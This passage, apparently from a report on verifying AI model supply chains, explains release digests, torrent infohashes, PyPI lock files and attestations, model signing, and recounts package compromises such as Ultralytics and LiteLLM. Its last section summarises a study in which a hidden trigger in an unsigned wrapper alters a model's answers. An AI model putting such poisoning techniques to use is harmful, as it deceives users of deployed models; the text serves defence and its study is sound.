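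The publisher can still delete an immutable release, but can't reuse its tag name. According to GitHub's *Immutable releases*, this applies even if someone deletes the whole repository and creates a new one with the same name. Whoever takes over an abandoned repository name therefore can't publish a different `v1.0`, but could still publish a malicious `v1.1`. On Hugging Face, by contrast, Unit 42 showed that the new owner of a deleted account name could publish models under all the old names.

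For each immutable release, GitHub also signs an attestation that contains the tag, the commit identifier and the digests of the files. GitHub's *Verifying the integrity of a release* gives the command for comparing a local file with it:

```
gh release verify-asset v1.0 model.safetensors
```

The attestation uses Sigstore's format, so people can also check it with other software, and someone who received the model from a colleague can check it too. The command doesn't work for the source code archives that GitHub offers with every release, because GitHub creates those only on request. Without a tag, the command compares the file with the latest release.

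GitHub's *gh release verify-asset* describes the attestation as "a claim made by GitHub", so the trust root is GitHub, not the model's developer. The attestation shows that a file was part of a release, but not how it was built. Publishers need another attestation for that, according to Joshi in *Automating Immutable GitHub Releases with Build Provenance*. An intruder with access to the publisher's account can also create a new immutable release containing a malicious model, and GitHub will sign it. It is therefore safer for programs to request a particular release than the latest one.

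### How an infohash covers a torrent

Sending a 17.6 GB model to 100,000 people means sending 1.76 million GB, which is expensive for a small company. With BitTorrent, downloaders also upload parts of the file to one another, so the publisher sends only a fraction of the total. Because users receive data from strangers, any of whom could send altered weights, the protocol uses a digest called the infohash to detect alterations.

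The person who creates a torrent uses software that divides the files into pieces, often of 256 KiB or more, and hashes each piece. It puts the hashes into a small block of data called the info dictionary, along with the files' names and sizes. The infohash is the hash of this dictionary:

$$\text{infohash} \rightarrow \text{info dictionary} \rightarrow \text{hashes of the pieces} \rightarrow \text{pieces}$$

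A magnet link contains the infohash and little else. As Hazel and Norberg (2008) explain in *Extension for Peers to Send Metadata Files*, this is enough to join the other downloaders and get the rest of the information from them. A download then goes roughly like this:

1. The user's software finds other computers that have the torrent with this infohash.
2. It gets the info dictionary from one or more of them, hashes it and compares the result with the infohash.
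3. It requests pieces from many computers, generally in random order.
4. It hashes each piece that arrives and compares the result with the info dictionary. If they differ, it discards the piece and requests it again.

The infohash therefore covers the weights, the configuration, the chat template and any Python code in the torrent, much as a Hugging Face commit does. Unlike Hugging Face's download tool, BitTorrent software has to check all the data against the hashes, because it accepts data from anyone.

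The BitTorrent protocol has two versions. *The BitTorrent Protocol Specification* (Cohen, 2008) specifies the original, which uses SHA-1. Work on the second began shortly after the 2017 attack on SHA-1, according to *BitTorrent v2*, a post by the developers of the BitTorrent library libtorrent.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash function | SHA-1 | SHA-256 |
| What the info dictionary contains for checking data | A hash for every piece | One hash for every file |
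| Smallest part that the software can check | A piece | A block of 16 KiB |
| Prefix in a magnet link | `btih` | `btmh` |

In version 2, the software hashes each 16 KiB block, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single root hash remains for the file. A 4.4 GB weight file has about 268,600 blocks, and 19 further hashes are enough to connect any one of them to the root. If a computer sends a bad block, the user's software can identify that computer and has to download only those 16 KiB again. In version 1, several computers may have contributed to a bad piece, so the software can't directly identify which one was at fault.

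The root hash depends only on the file's contents, so identical files have the same root in any version 2 torrent. This hash differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256, so the user still has to run `sha256sum` to compare a finished download with a pointer on Hugging Face.

Version 1 torrents remain reasonably safe against strangers, because only a torrent's creator could use the SHA-1 attack. The creator would have to prepare two versions of a piece and send them to different people. A torrent can also support both versions of the protocol. *The BitTorrent Protocol Specification v2* (Cohen, 2017) requires software that downloads through both to check that every piece matches both sets of hashes.

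An infohash also permanently identifies one exact version of the files, so the publisher has to post a new link for every correction, and the old torrent doesn't show that a newer one exists. The download stops working once nobody offers the files, but anyone who keeps the torrent's metadata can use it to check a copy years later without contacting the publisher.

### Where the magnet link came from

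Torrent software can confirm that a user received the files that match an infohash, but not whose files they are. A magnet link usually includes a readable name, and the creator can write anything there. Cohen's specifications call the name in the info dictionary "purely advisory". Anyone can create a torrent named after a well-known model, put altered weights in it and post the link, and every piece will pass the hash check. The user therefore has to judge the link by who posted it.

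The French company Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 by posting a magnet link from its X account. It released a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, the same way that December. For people who took the link from that account, the infohash was in effect a digest from the publisher, so they could check the pieces no matter who supplied them. They still had to trust that Mistral controlled the account and that X displayed the post correctly. An intruder with the account's password could have posted a link to another model, and users would have had no quick way to tell because the posts had no separate signature.

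Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, an anonymous user leaked them in a torrent posted on the message board 4chan. The torrent's infohash ensured that everyone who used that link got the same files, but not that the files were Meta's. Someone then proposed adding the magnet link to the instructions in Meta's GitHub repository. Anyone can propose such a change, but the proposal appears at an address under Meta's name, so a hasty reader could have mistaken the link for an official one.

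Downloaders of the leaked files needed a reference digest from someone with an authentic copy. The developers of llama.cpp, which first became popular as a way to run LLaMA on ordinary computers, published a list of SHA-256 digests for the model's files. They could do this without distributing the weights, since nobody can reconstruct a file from its digest. In May 2023 they added a script, proposed by KASR (2023) in *platform independent script to verify sha256 checksums*, that computes the digests of a user's files and compares them with the list. A match showed that the user had the same files as the developers, but the user still had to trust that the developers' copies were authentic, because Meta had not signed the weights.

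## Software package managers

Programmers usually install libraries with a package manager, a program that downloads a piece of software along with everything it depends on. For Python, the main language of AI work, the usual choices are pip and the newer uv, and both download from the Python Package Index (PyPI) by default. A developer can make either one check the SHA-256 digest of every file it installs. But developers seldom get the weights of a large model through a package manager, which normally installs only the code that downloads them later.

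### Weights in the package, or fetched later

If a package contains its model's weights, the package's digest covers them too. This works well for a speech detector of a few megabytes, but not for a large language model. PyPI's *Storage Limits* lists default limits of 100 MB per file and 10 GB per project. A 14 GB model would need at least 140 files, and its first release would exceed the project limit.

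Compression can help with some kinds of data. *Distributing Large Files with PyPI Packages* gives the example of a Japanese dictionary that shrinks from 250 MB to 50 MB. Trained weights look almost random, so they shrink much less. Publishers can also ask for a higher limit. PyPI generally grants up to 200 MiB for small pretrained models and turns down requests for large ones. Its administrators have sometimes suggested that a package download its large files separately, as most AI packages do.

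Suppose a developer installs Hugging Face's transformers library and uses it to load IBM's Granite:

1. The developer runs `pip install transformers`. Pip asks PyPI which files exist and receives an address and a SHA-256 digest for each.
2. Pip picks the newest suitable version, downloads it, hashes it and compares the result with PyPI's digest.
3. It does the same for each package that transformers needs, including `huggingface_hub`.
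4. It unpacks everything and exits. The package manager's checks stop here.
5. The developer's program calls `from_pretrained("ibm-granite/granite-4.1-8b")`, and `huggingface_hub` downloads 17.6 GB from the hub.

Pip has checked all the code but not the weights. Developers can protect the weights too by putting the model's digest in their package's code, as OpenAI does in Whisper. The package's digest then indirectly covers the weights. Without the model's digest, two computers with identical packages can run different models if the model repository's `main` branch changes between downloads.

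### Digests and lock files

PyPI supplies both the file and the digest in step 2, so the comparison detects a damaged download but not an intruder on PyPI or in the publisher's account. A lock file does better. It lists every package an application needs, with exact versions and digests, and the developer keeps it with the application's code. In the format that pip reads, an entry looks like this:

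```
litellm==1.83.0 --hash=sha256:<64 hexadecimal characters>
```

If any entry in a requirements file has a digest, pip requires one for every package, including indirect dependencies, and stops if a digest is missing or doesn't match. uv's lock file also contains digests, and uv checks downloads against them. A lock file created after an attack preserves the malicious version, as a pinned commit does.

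A list of version numbers doesn't let developers verify the files they install. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that the popular command `pip freeze` doesn't produce a lock file, because it records versions without digests. One version often consists of several files for different operating systems and processors, and publishers can add more after the release. An attacker with a stolen token could therefore have added a malicious file to a version that people had trusted for years. In July 2026 PyPI began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to an announcement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. PyPI knew of no attacks that had used this method.

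Even a correct digest doesn't fully determine which files an installer puts on the disk. Python packages are usually ZIP archives, and uv unpacked certain specially constructed archives differently from most other installers, so two developers could have checked the same digest and installed different files. PyPI now rejects such archives and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them there.

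### Trusted publishing and attestations

A publisher traditionally uploads packages with an API token, which works until somebody revokes it. Trusted publishing removes the need to store one. The publisher tells PyPI which repository and workflow may upload the package. A workflow is a script that a service such as GitHub runs to build and release software. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement of its identity, which PyPI exchanges for a token that soon expires.

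An attacker can't find such a token in an old configuration file and use it months later. But someone who can change the workflow doesn't need to steal a token, because PyPI will accept whatever the workflow uploads.

With trusted publishing, PyPI knows where an upload came from. PEP 740, a Python standard, lets everyone else check this too. The workflow signs an attestation with a short-lived Sigstore key. According to PyPI (2024), the attestation links a file to the source repository, workflow and commit that produced it. PyPI verifies attestations on upload and rejects any that fail. It previously accepted signatures made with the older PGP system, but later discovered that nobody could verify many of them. Trail of Bits, which worked on the new system, says in *Attestations* (2024) that most projects already using trusted publishing would not have to change anything.

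An attestation helps a reviewer find the source code, but it doesn't guarantee that the package contains only that code. A workflow can download other material while it builds the package, and the attestation will still be valid.

| Mechanism | What it shows | Who checks it by default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digest in the index | The file is the one PyPI lists | Pip, after the download |
| Lock file with digests | The file is the one that someone locked earlier | Pip and uv, if the developer supplies the lock |
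| Trusted publishing | An approved workflow made the upload | PyPI, during the upload |
| PEP 740 attestation | Which repository, workflow and commit the file came from | PyPI, during the upload |

Neither pip nor uv appears to verify attestations by default, and Python's *PEP 740* deliberately makes no recommendation about whether installers should. Installers couldn't require attestations today because most packages would fail the check. PyPI's review of the year (2025) reported that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing and that over 20% of uploaded files came through it. Attestations accompanied 17% of uploads, or roughly 660,000 of the year's 3.9 million new files. These are shares of uploads, so they don't show how much of what people install has an attestation.

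Someone who steals an ordinary upload token can therefore publish a package without an attestation, and pip will install it. *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations*, a post on the blog snarky.ca, suggests detecting this with the newer lock format `pylock.toml`, which can record attestation data for each package. If a project has always published through one workflow and its newest version has no attestation, the difference will appear when a developer updates the lock file, but a person or tool still has to check for it.

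### Linux distributions, conda and npm

Debian signs its package index, which PyPI doesn't do. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) describes how Debian signs a "Release" file that is linked to each package by a chain of digests, so the user's computer can check packages from any mirror with a key it already has. Distributions that use the RPM format sign the packages individually. Conda, a package manager popular in scientific computing, lists digests in an index for each channel, but most users depend on the server to supply an accurate index. JavaScript's npm has Sigstore attestations like PyPI's, and *Are we attested yet?*, a site that tracks them, points developers to a separate command, `npm audit signatures`, for verifying installed packages. Of these systems, only the Linux distributions routinely check a signature independent of the publisher on every installation.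 The signature comes from the distribution rather than the original developer, so users rely on the distribution's staff to have chosen the right software.

### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics makes YOLO, a popular family of models that find objects in images. Its PyPI package contains the code and fetches the weights later. In early December 2024, an attacker opened pull requests on GitHub with shell commands hidden in their branch names. One of the project's workflows ran the commands, which let the attacker plant files in a cache that the release workflow also used.

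The Ultralytics project's own build system produced versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 of its Python package with a cryptocurrency miner that wasn't in the source repository. A few days later the attacker released two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, using an old PyPI token that the project had not revoked when it adopted trusted publishing. By then the package had about 60 million total downloads. There seems to be no reliable count for the four malicious versions.

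The attestations on the first two versions correctly named Ultralytics' repository and workflow, so they did not stop the attack, but they did help with the investigation. Martin-Jones's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* credits trusted publishing and attestations with letting responders audit the malicious activity during and after the incident. Investigators could trace the published file to its commit and workflow, find no miner in the source code, and conclude that it had been added during the build. The direct uploads could not have carried the workflow's attestation, and its absence was also a clue.

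### Malware in a packaged model, May 2025

In May 2025, ReversingLabs, the security company behind the "nullifAI" report, found a different kind of attack on PyPI. The attackers had published three packages, including `aliyun-ai-labs-sdk`, as tools for Alibaba's cloud AI services, but the packages had no such function. When a developer imported one, its startup code loaded a PyTorch model file, and a pickle in that file ran code that collected information about the computer and its user.

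The malicious packages were online for less than a day and were downloaded about 1,600 times in total. Here the model was inside the package, so PyPI's digest covered the malware too. The attacker probably chose a model file because security tools for Python packages focus on Python code and may not open pickle files. Trusted publishing would not have prevented the attack either, because anyone can publish a new package under an unused name.

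### LiteLLM, March and October 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use more than a hundred language models through one interface. It contains no weights, but the computers that run it tend to hold valuable keys for AI services. Attackers got malicious versions of it onto PyPI twice in 2026.

On March 24, someone used a token exposed through Trivy, a compromised security scanner, to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of LiteLLM to PyPI. Both contained malware that collected credentials. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before it quarantined the package. LiteLLM normally has around 1,700 installations a minute, or about 258,000 in that time, so PyPI concluded that 40–50% of installations took whatever version was newest. Projects with a lock file from before the attack would not have installed the malware.

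LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) says the versions were available for only about 40 minutes. This is hard to reconcile with PyPI's count, because at the normal rate there would have been only 68,000 installations in that time, even if every one had fetched a bad version. Mirrors and scanners also download new releases, which could explain some of the difference. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) later listed SHA-256 digests for releases its team had audited, so users could check their downloads against a source other than PyPI's own index.

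LiteLLM then rebuilt its release system. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists trusted publishing, signed container images and separate repositories for testing and releasing. According to LiteLLM, the new system itself "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, on October 21.

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace it to a mistake five months earlier:

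| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| May 27 | A LiteLLM developer accidentally publishes a file containing the master key to an internal tool; the company removes the file but doesn't revoke the key |
| October 10 | An attacker uses the key to enter the tool and takes a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization |
| After October 10 | The attacker steals the tokens of two engineers and changes the release repository so that it takes its code from a malicious one |
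| October 21, 11:40 UTC | The malicious version appears on PyPI and in container registries |
| October 21, 13:23 UTC | The PyPI releases are frozen |
| October 21, 14:20 UTC | LiteLLM finishes removing the container images |

The release repository had strict approval rules, and the attacker at first failed to get the change approved, but the owner's token could turn the rules off. A release also normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. A few days earlier, the company had relaxed this requirement to speed up bug fixes, letting any two engineers release a version, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang concede that the owner's token could have removed the device requirement anyway.

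PyPI accepted the upload because it came from the system LiteLLM had authorized. Any attestation from that system would have named the genuine release repository. Someone who followed the attestation to the commit might have noticed the change of source, but hardly anyone does that before installing a routine update.

The package had about 49,000 downloads, according to figures from the security company Wiz cited in Martin (2026), *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected computer, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. As of Martin's October 26 report, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach.

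Attackers also target model developers' official libraries. According to LiteLLM, in May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of `mistralai`, Mistral's package for using its models over the internet, as part of a campaign that also hit more than 170 npm packages.

Users could have avoided both bad releases of LiteLLM by waiting a day. PyPI recommends such a delay, called a dependency cooldown. Setting `exclude-newer = "P3D"` makes uv ignore releases less than three days old, and pip has a similar option. Cooldowns also delay security fixes, so tools that update dependencies automatically often exempt them. Cooldowns depend on somebody examining new releases in the meantime. PyPI received 13 reports from concerned users in March and might receive fewer if everyone waited, although security companies scan new uploads without installing them.

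### Dependency confusion

Many companies have a private index for internal packages and use PyPI for the rest. Suppose Acme's private index has version 1.4 of a package called `acme-tokenizer`. An attacker learns the name from a leaked lock file or an error message and publishes `acme-tokenizer` 99.0 on PyPI. If Acme's developers add their private index with pip's `--extra-index-url` option, pip checks both indexes and installs the higher version, which is the attacker's.

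This is called dependency confusion. The security researcher Alex Birsan demonstrated it in 2021 against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organizations, as McCann recounts. In December 2022 it affected PyTorch, whose experimental nightly builds needed a package called `torchtriton` from PyTorch's own index. Someone else registered the same name on PyPI, and people who installed the Linux nightly builds with pip between December 25 and 30 got that package instead. It collected files such as SSH keys and sent them off the users' machines.

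PyPI's own digest doesn't prevent the substitution, but a lock file with digests does, if the developer made it from the right package. The risk returns with each update, when the package manager selects versions again. Uv is safer because, by default, it takes a package only from the first index that has it. With pip, companies can use a single internal server that controls which names may come from PyPI. Both protections depend on correct configuration, and a developer who gets it wrong may see no error.

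### A proposal to sign the delivery route

McCann argues that the package itself should carry proof of where it came from. In this design, every registry has its own key pair. The publisher signs a package, then the registry checks the signature and contents and adds a signed statement that it accepted the package for distribution. A company called Acme, for example, would specify in its project settings that everything under `@acme` must come from its private registry, and would record a fingerprint of that registry's public key there.

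The installer would request those packages only from Acme's registry and verify both signatures. If a package had a statement from any other registry, the fingerprint wouldn't match and the installer would reject it. McCann compares eight package systems and finds none that requires all of this. The closest is NuGet, Microsoft's system for .NET software, which has optional registry signatures but doesn't enforce them during installation by default.

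The paper summarizes the protection with an inequality:

$$P(\text{attack}) \leq P(\text{settings compromised}) \times P(\text{registry key compromised})$$

McCann assumes that nobody can steal the registry's key, which makes the second factor, and therefore the product, zero. This result mostly restates the assumption. Multiplying the two factors is also questionable, because the expected fingerprint is in the same settings file as the rule for `@acme`. An attacker who can edit that file could insert a malicious registry's fingerprint and wouldn't need Acme's key. McCann recognizes the problem and recommends storing fingerprints in a separate, protected file, which would be a considerable improvement.

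In practice, the design still needs configuration. McCann's main complaint about existing defenses is that they fail silently when misconfigured, but the new signatures also prevent nothing if a company forgets to set the rule for `@acme`. They would still let an auditor examine an installed package months later and find out which registry delivered it, whereas an ordinary Python package contains no signed record of this.

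Adapting the design to PyPI would also take work, because the design relies on prefixes such as `@acme` that belong to one organization, and PyPI package names traditionally have no such prefixes. The system has no way to revoke a stolen publisher key, and a user who receives a false fingerprint at the start will keep trusting it. Verification took only 1–2 milliseconds in McCann's tests, but the test projects had at most 2.4 KB of source code. For a package of several gigabytes, hashing the contents would take far longer than checking the signatures.

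The idea is sound for companies with private registries, and it would have stopped the `torchtriton` attack if PyTorch's users had set the rule. It would not have stopped either LiteLLM release, because both came from PyPI, which was the correct registry. It also does not cover weights that a package downloads after installation. Those are verified only if the package's code checks their digest, as Whisper's does.

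## Signatures that travel with the model

A publisher can sign a model once, and anyone who receives a copy can check the signature, whether the copy came from a hub, a mirror or a colleague's disk. The main format is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer led its development and released stable software in April 2025 and a specification in June. The cryptography works well, but few publishers sign their models, and users have to know whose signature to expect.

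### From files to a signed list

The publisher's software signs a model in four steps:

1. It computes a digest of each file, usually with SHA-256.
2. It lists the path and digest of every file in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest and the signature together in a small separate file, often called `model.sig`, which the publisher uploads with the model.

The user's software then does the following:

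1. It checks that the signature fits the manifest and comes from the signer the user expects.
2. It hashes the files on the user's disk and builds a second manifest from them.
3. It compares the two manifests and rejects the model if they differ.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) calls the OMS signature detached because it leaves the model's files unchanged. The weights of a signed model therefore still match the SHA-256 digests in Hugging Face's pointers. CoSAI considered putting the signature inside the model files, but developers would then have had to adapt every model format.

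The signature file has three layers, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). The innermost layer is an in-toto statement, a standard format for attestations, which contains the manifest. An envelope around the statement adds the signature. The outer layer, a Sigstore bundle, adds what the software needs to check the signature, such as a certificate. OMS uses this bundle even for publishers who don't sign through Sigstore.

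A publisher who corrects a chat template has to sign a new manifest but needs to rehash only the changed file. The software can also split very large files into pieces, 1 GB each by default, and hash several pieces at once.

### Keys, certificates and accounts

There are three main ways to sign the manifest, and the user needs different information to check each one:

| Method | What the publisher must protect | What the user must already know |
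| --- | --- | --- |
| Held key | The private key | The publisher's public key |
| Certificate | The private key | The certificate of an authority that vouches for the key |
| Sigstore | A login account | The account's name and the service that handles its login |

The simplest method is to sign with a private key, which the publisher keeps in a file or, more safely, on a hardware device that can sign without revealing the key. If the publisher replaces the private key, every user needs the new public key.

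A certificate is a signed statement from an authority that a particular public key belongs to a particular organization. It makes keys easier to replace, because users who trust the authority can accept the organization's new keys without looking them up. A company can also act as its own authority, but then no outsider has confirmed its name.

With Sigstore, the publisher doesn't keep a private key at all:

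1. The signer logs in with an account at a service such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. An automated build system can use an identity of its own.
2. The software generates a new pair of keys, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the public key to the account for a few minutes.
3. The software signs the manifest and discards the private key.
4. Sigstore's public log records the signature and the certificate, and the software copies proof of this entry into the signature file.

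The certificate expires long before most people download the model. They can still verify the signature, because the log entry shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

The log also makes it visible when a rogue insider releases a model in the company's name, but it doesn't prevent the release, although Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* says it does. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) recommends that publishers monitor the log for entries under their own identity, but the monitoring tool was still in development at the time. Companies that don't want a public record of when they sign things can run a private copy of Sigstore.

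### Verifying an IBM Granite model

Suppose a user has downloaded `granite-4.1-8b`, the 17.6 GB model from the first section, and wants to know whether the files are IBM's. IBM publishes instructions for Granite models on its website, with a warning that signing is experimental and may change. The user installs the verification software from PyPI, opens the model's folder and runs the software's `verify` command with these inputs:

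| Input | Value for a Granite model |
| --- | --- |
| Folder to check | The one that contains the model |
| Signature file | `model.sig` |
| Account that should have signed | `Granite.Preview@ibm.com` |
| Service that handles the account's login | IBM's own |
| Items to skip | Git's own data (`.git` and `.gitattributes`) |

The software first checks that the certificate in `model.sig` names both the account `Granite.Preview@ibm.com` and IBM's login service. The login service matters because a different one might let a stranger register the same name. The software also checks the signature and the proof that the signature is in the log.

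The software then hashes the files. The folder contains 16, but it skips `.gitattributes` and the signature itself, so it should compare 14 digests with IBM's manifest. If they all match, it prints "Verification succeeded".

The result depends on what has happened to the copy:

| Copy that the user received | Result |
| --- | --- |
| IBM's files, unchanged | Succeeds |
| One altered weight, or one altered character in the chat template | Fails |
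| `config.json` is missing | Fails |
| Someone has added a Python file | Fails, unless the user has chosen to ignore unsigned files |
| Altered files with a new signature from another account | Fails, because the account isn't IBM's |
| An older Granite release with its original signature | Succeeds, if IBM used the same identity |
| `model.sig` is missing | The software has nothing to check |

Red Hat tested signature checking with a missing file on an earlier model, Granite 3.2. When `config.json` was deleted from a signed copy, the software reported "Signature mismatch". Verification fails the same way whether a user left out a file to save space or an attacker tampered with the model. A harmless correction to the README also causes a failure, unless IBM excluded that file when it signed the model.

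The option to ignore unsigned files lets people keep their own notes in the model's folder, but it weakens the check. For example, some models store their chat template in the tokenizer settings, but the transformers library uses a separate file called `chat_template.jinja` instead if one exists. An attacker could add that file without changing any file the publisher signed.

Users also have to trust the verification software. Sigstore's *Releases* lists a serious bug in version 1.0, the first stable release. When verification failed, the command-line tool also printed that it had passed and reported success to the script that called it. An automated system that relied on that report would have accepted every altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug. NVIDIA recommends checking the software's SHA-256 digest when installing it with pip. This is sensible because a malicious copy could approve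 any model.

IBM's instructions begin with a Git command that fetches all the old versions of the weights along with the current one. Users who downloaded the model with Hugging Face's Python library don't need that step, but the library's cache consists of links to files stored elsewhere, so they will probably have to turn on the `--allow_symlinks` option.

### Where the expected identity comes from

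In Red Hat's demonstration, the person running it, not IBM, signed the copy of Granite 3.2 with an ordinary account, then verified it against that account and got "Verification succeeded". An attacker could do the same with an altered model and tell users to expect the attacker's account. The verification software has no built-in list of trustworthy signers, so the user has to find out from somewhere else whose signature to require.

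IBM's website is a good source for the name of the expected signer, because someone who breaks into IBM's Hugging Face account can't change it. The model's Hugging Face page is a worse source, because the same intruder could replace the files, the signature and the signer's name there in a single commit.

The two sources can also differ for innocent reasons. The hub page for IBM's *granitelib core r1.0*, a collection of adapters (small sets of extra weights that specialize a model for a task), gives the signer as `Granite-sign@ibm.com`, not `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`. If a user tries the wrong address, verification fails, and they may be tempted to accept whichever address works. IBM could prevent this by listing on its website which identity signed each release.

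NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells users to check signatures with a certificate downloaded from the same online service that provides the models and signatures. This lets them detect changes to a copy they got elsewhere, but someone who had taken over the service could replace the model, signature and certificate. Users can reduce this risk by saving the first certificate they download and comparing it with any later one. A difference might only mean that NVIDIA has renewed its certificate, but it would be worth asking NVIDIA.

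### Who signs models

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its own catalog. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it signs each version just before publication. The website marks these models with a "Signed" badge, and the command-line tool lists which models have a signed version. The badge shows that a signature exists, but users have to download the signature and check it themselves.

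The catalog also includes models that other companies developed. NVIDIA's example of the badge is a 131 GB copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Its signature shows that NVIDIA published the files, but not that they match what Meta released, so users rely on NVIDIA to have obtained and packaged the model correctly.

Verification is more awkward for NIM, NVIDIA's ready-made containers for running models. A NIM container compares checksums automatically but doesn't check the signature. To check it, the user has to find out which version of the model the container uses, download that version from the catalog along with the signature and certificate, and run the verification software. As written, these steps check a second copy of the model, so someone who wants to verify the copy the container has loaded has to compare the two.

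IBM began signing its models with the Granite 4.0 release. Soule and Bergmann announced in *IBM Granite 4.0* that every version of the new models would come with a `model.sig` file. IBM's *Granite* states that, as of April 29, 2026, the company is signing its released language, vision, speech and embedding models, as well as its guardian models, which detect harmful content. The statement doesn't mention Granite's time-series models.

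Many other developers do not sign their models. Qwen3-8B, for example, has no signature file. HiddenLayer reported in 2025 that Google had begun prototyping model signing.

Hugging Face treats a `model.sig` like any other file. Neither `hf cache verify` nor Kaggle's download tool checks the publisher's signature. Sigstore designed its software so that a hub could verify a signature when the publisher uploads the model and show the result on the model's page, or sign models that arrive unsigned. CoSAI also wants hubs to reject uploads with invalid signatures or with files that aren't on the signed list. If NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face goes through, NVIDIA, which signs everything in its own catalog, will decide how the largest hub handles signatures.

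### How often publishers signed in 2023

Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, counted signatures before OMS existed. They compared Hugging Face with PyPI, Docker Hub (the main registry for containers) and Maven Central (the main one for Java software). The last column multiplies the two before it:

| Registry | Policy or tools | Signed in 2023 | Valid signatures among those | Valid signatures among all items |
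| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maven Central | Requires signatures | 97.1% | 72.9% | 71% |
| Docker Hub | Provides a signing tool | 1.0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| PyPI | Discouraged signatures, then dropped them in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Hugging Face | None | 0.1% | 23.9% | 0.015% |

The Hugging Face figures are for Git commits. People had signed roughly 1,240 of about 2.02 million commits in 2023, and the website showed 296 of the signed commits as verified, or about one in 6,800 of all commits. The study covered only repositories with at least five commits and left out models that require permission to download.

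On Maven Central and PyPI, more than 99% of the signature failures came from problems with public keys, such as keys that had expired or couldn't be found, so a low share of valid signatures doesn't mean that attackers were at work. Some of the expired keys were still valid when people first downloaded the software. But on Maven Central, 16.8% of the items with expired keys were signed after the expiration date, so those signatures were never valid. Schorlemmer and colleagues couldn't find out what caused the failures on Hugging Face, because the company doesn't publish its users' keys and declined to share them.

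Docker Hub got a perfect score because its tool doesn't let anyone upload a bad signature. Sigstore should help in a similar way because its keys last only a few minutes, so publishers have no long-term key to lose or forget to renew.

Schorlemmer and colleagues also found no effect on signing from well-known attacks, such as the one on the software company SolarWinds in 2020, or from government and industry recommendations to use signatures. The registry's policy mattered much more, and maintainers who had signed once tended to continue. The study can't fully separate policy from other differences between the registries, but the pattern is very strong.

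Later developments are consistent with this. PyPI built attestations into its upload system, and by 2025, 17% of uploads included them. NVIDIA went from signing none of its models on NGC to signing all of them because it made signing part of its publishing process.

A new count of signed commits on Hugging Face would probably give a figure far higher than 0.1%, but it would be misleading because most of the signatures would be the Hub's own, not the publishers'.

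### Missing, outdated and unfamiliar signatures

Rejecting every unsigned model protects against deleted signatures. This rule is practical for NVIDIA's catalog and IBM's recent Granite models, because both companies have announced what they sign. A company that runs models can enforce the rule on its own servers, as in the proposed check for KServe. The rule would block nearly every model if applied to all of Hugging Face.

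An old release with a valid signature also passes verification. The specification doesn't list a version number or expiration date among the contents of a signature file. The file has room for extra information, and NVIDIA gives the version as an example of what publishers might add later. A signed version number would help a user who wants a particular release, but only something like The Update Framework's expiring metadata would show whether a newer one exists. Users can also look up the signing time in Sigstore's log. If the signature is a year old and the publisher normally releases a model every few months, the copy may well be out of date.

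Unfamiliar signers are harder to handle because many are legitimate. Anyone who quantizes or fine-tunes a model has to sign the result themselves, since the original signature no longer matches the files. CoSAI recommends that companies decide in advance which signers they accept, and check the signer's identity before reading the rest of the signature file. A stranger's valid signature still helps connect several releases to the same person and hold that person responsible if a release turns out to be malicious.

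People other than a model's developer can also sign it. *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, by ralphbean, proposes a way to manage these signatures as a model moves from its developer to Hugging Face and then into a company. Each party would add its own attestation about the same root hash, a single digest computed from the list of all the files. The attestations could be separate files or lines in one shared file. A company's security team could then sign a statement that it had tested the model, and the company's servers could require both that signature and the developer's.

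### Files outside the signature

OMS can cover every file in a release, but the publisher can leave some out. Since version 1.1.0, the signature has included a list of the files that the signer chose to ignore, and the verification software can skip them automatically. Users should read this list before relying on the result, since it is harmless to ignore a file like `.gitattributes` but not the chat template. Each signature on IBM's adapters covers only the files in that adapter's folder, so the base model needs a separate check.

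*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* studied what an attacker can do with unsigned files. Applications usually run a model through a wrapper, a script that prepares the prompts, formats the answers, and reads its settings from a metadata file. The researchers hid a marker in the wrapper and put two digests in the metadata. When the marker and the wrapper's text both matched these digests, the wrapper changed the model's answer without changing the weights, in most tests by adding a harmless banner.

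Across the five models in the main experiment, the altered answer appeared in 91–100% of cases without any defense, and in 75–82% when the defender signed the weights but not the wrapper and metadata. The signature did not stop any of the attacks, because signing the weights cannot block a script that runs after the model has finished. The paper attributes rates below 100% to how the software displayed, parsed or filtered the answers.

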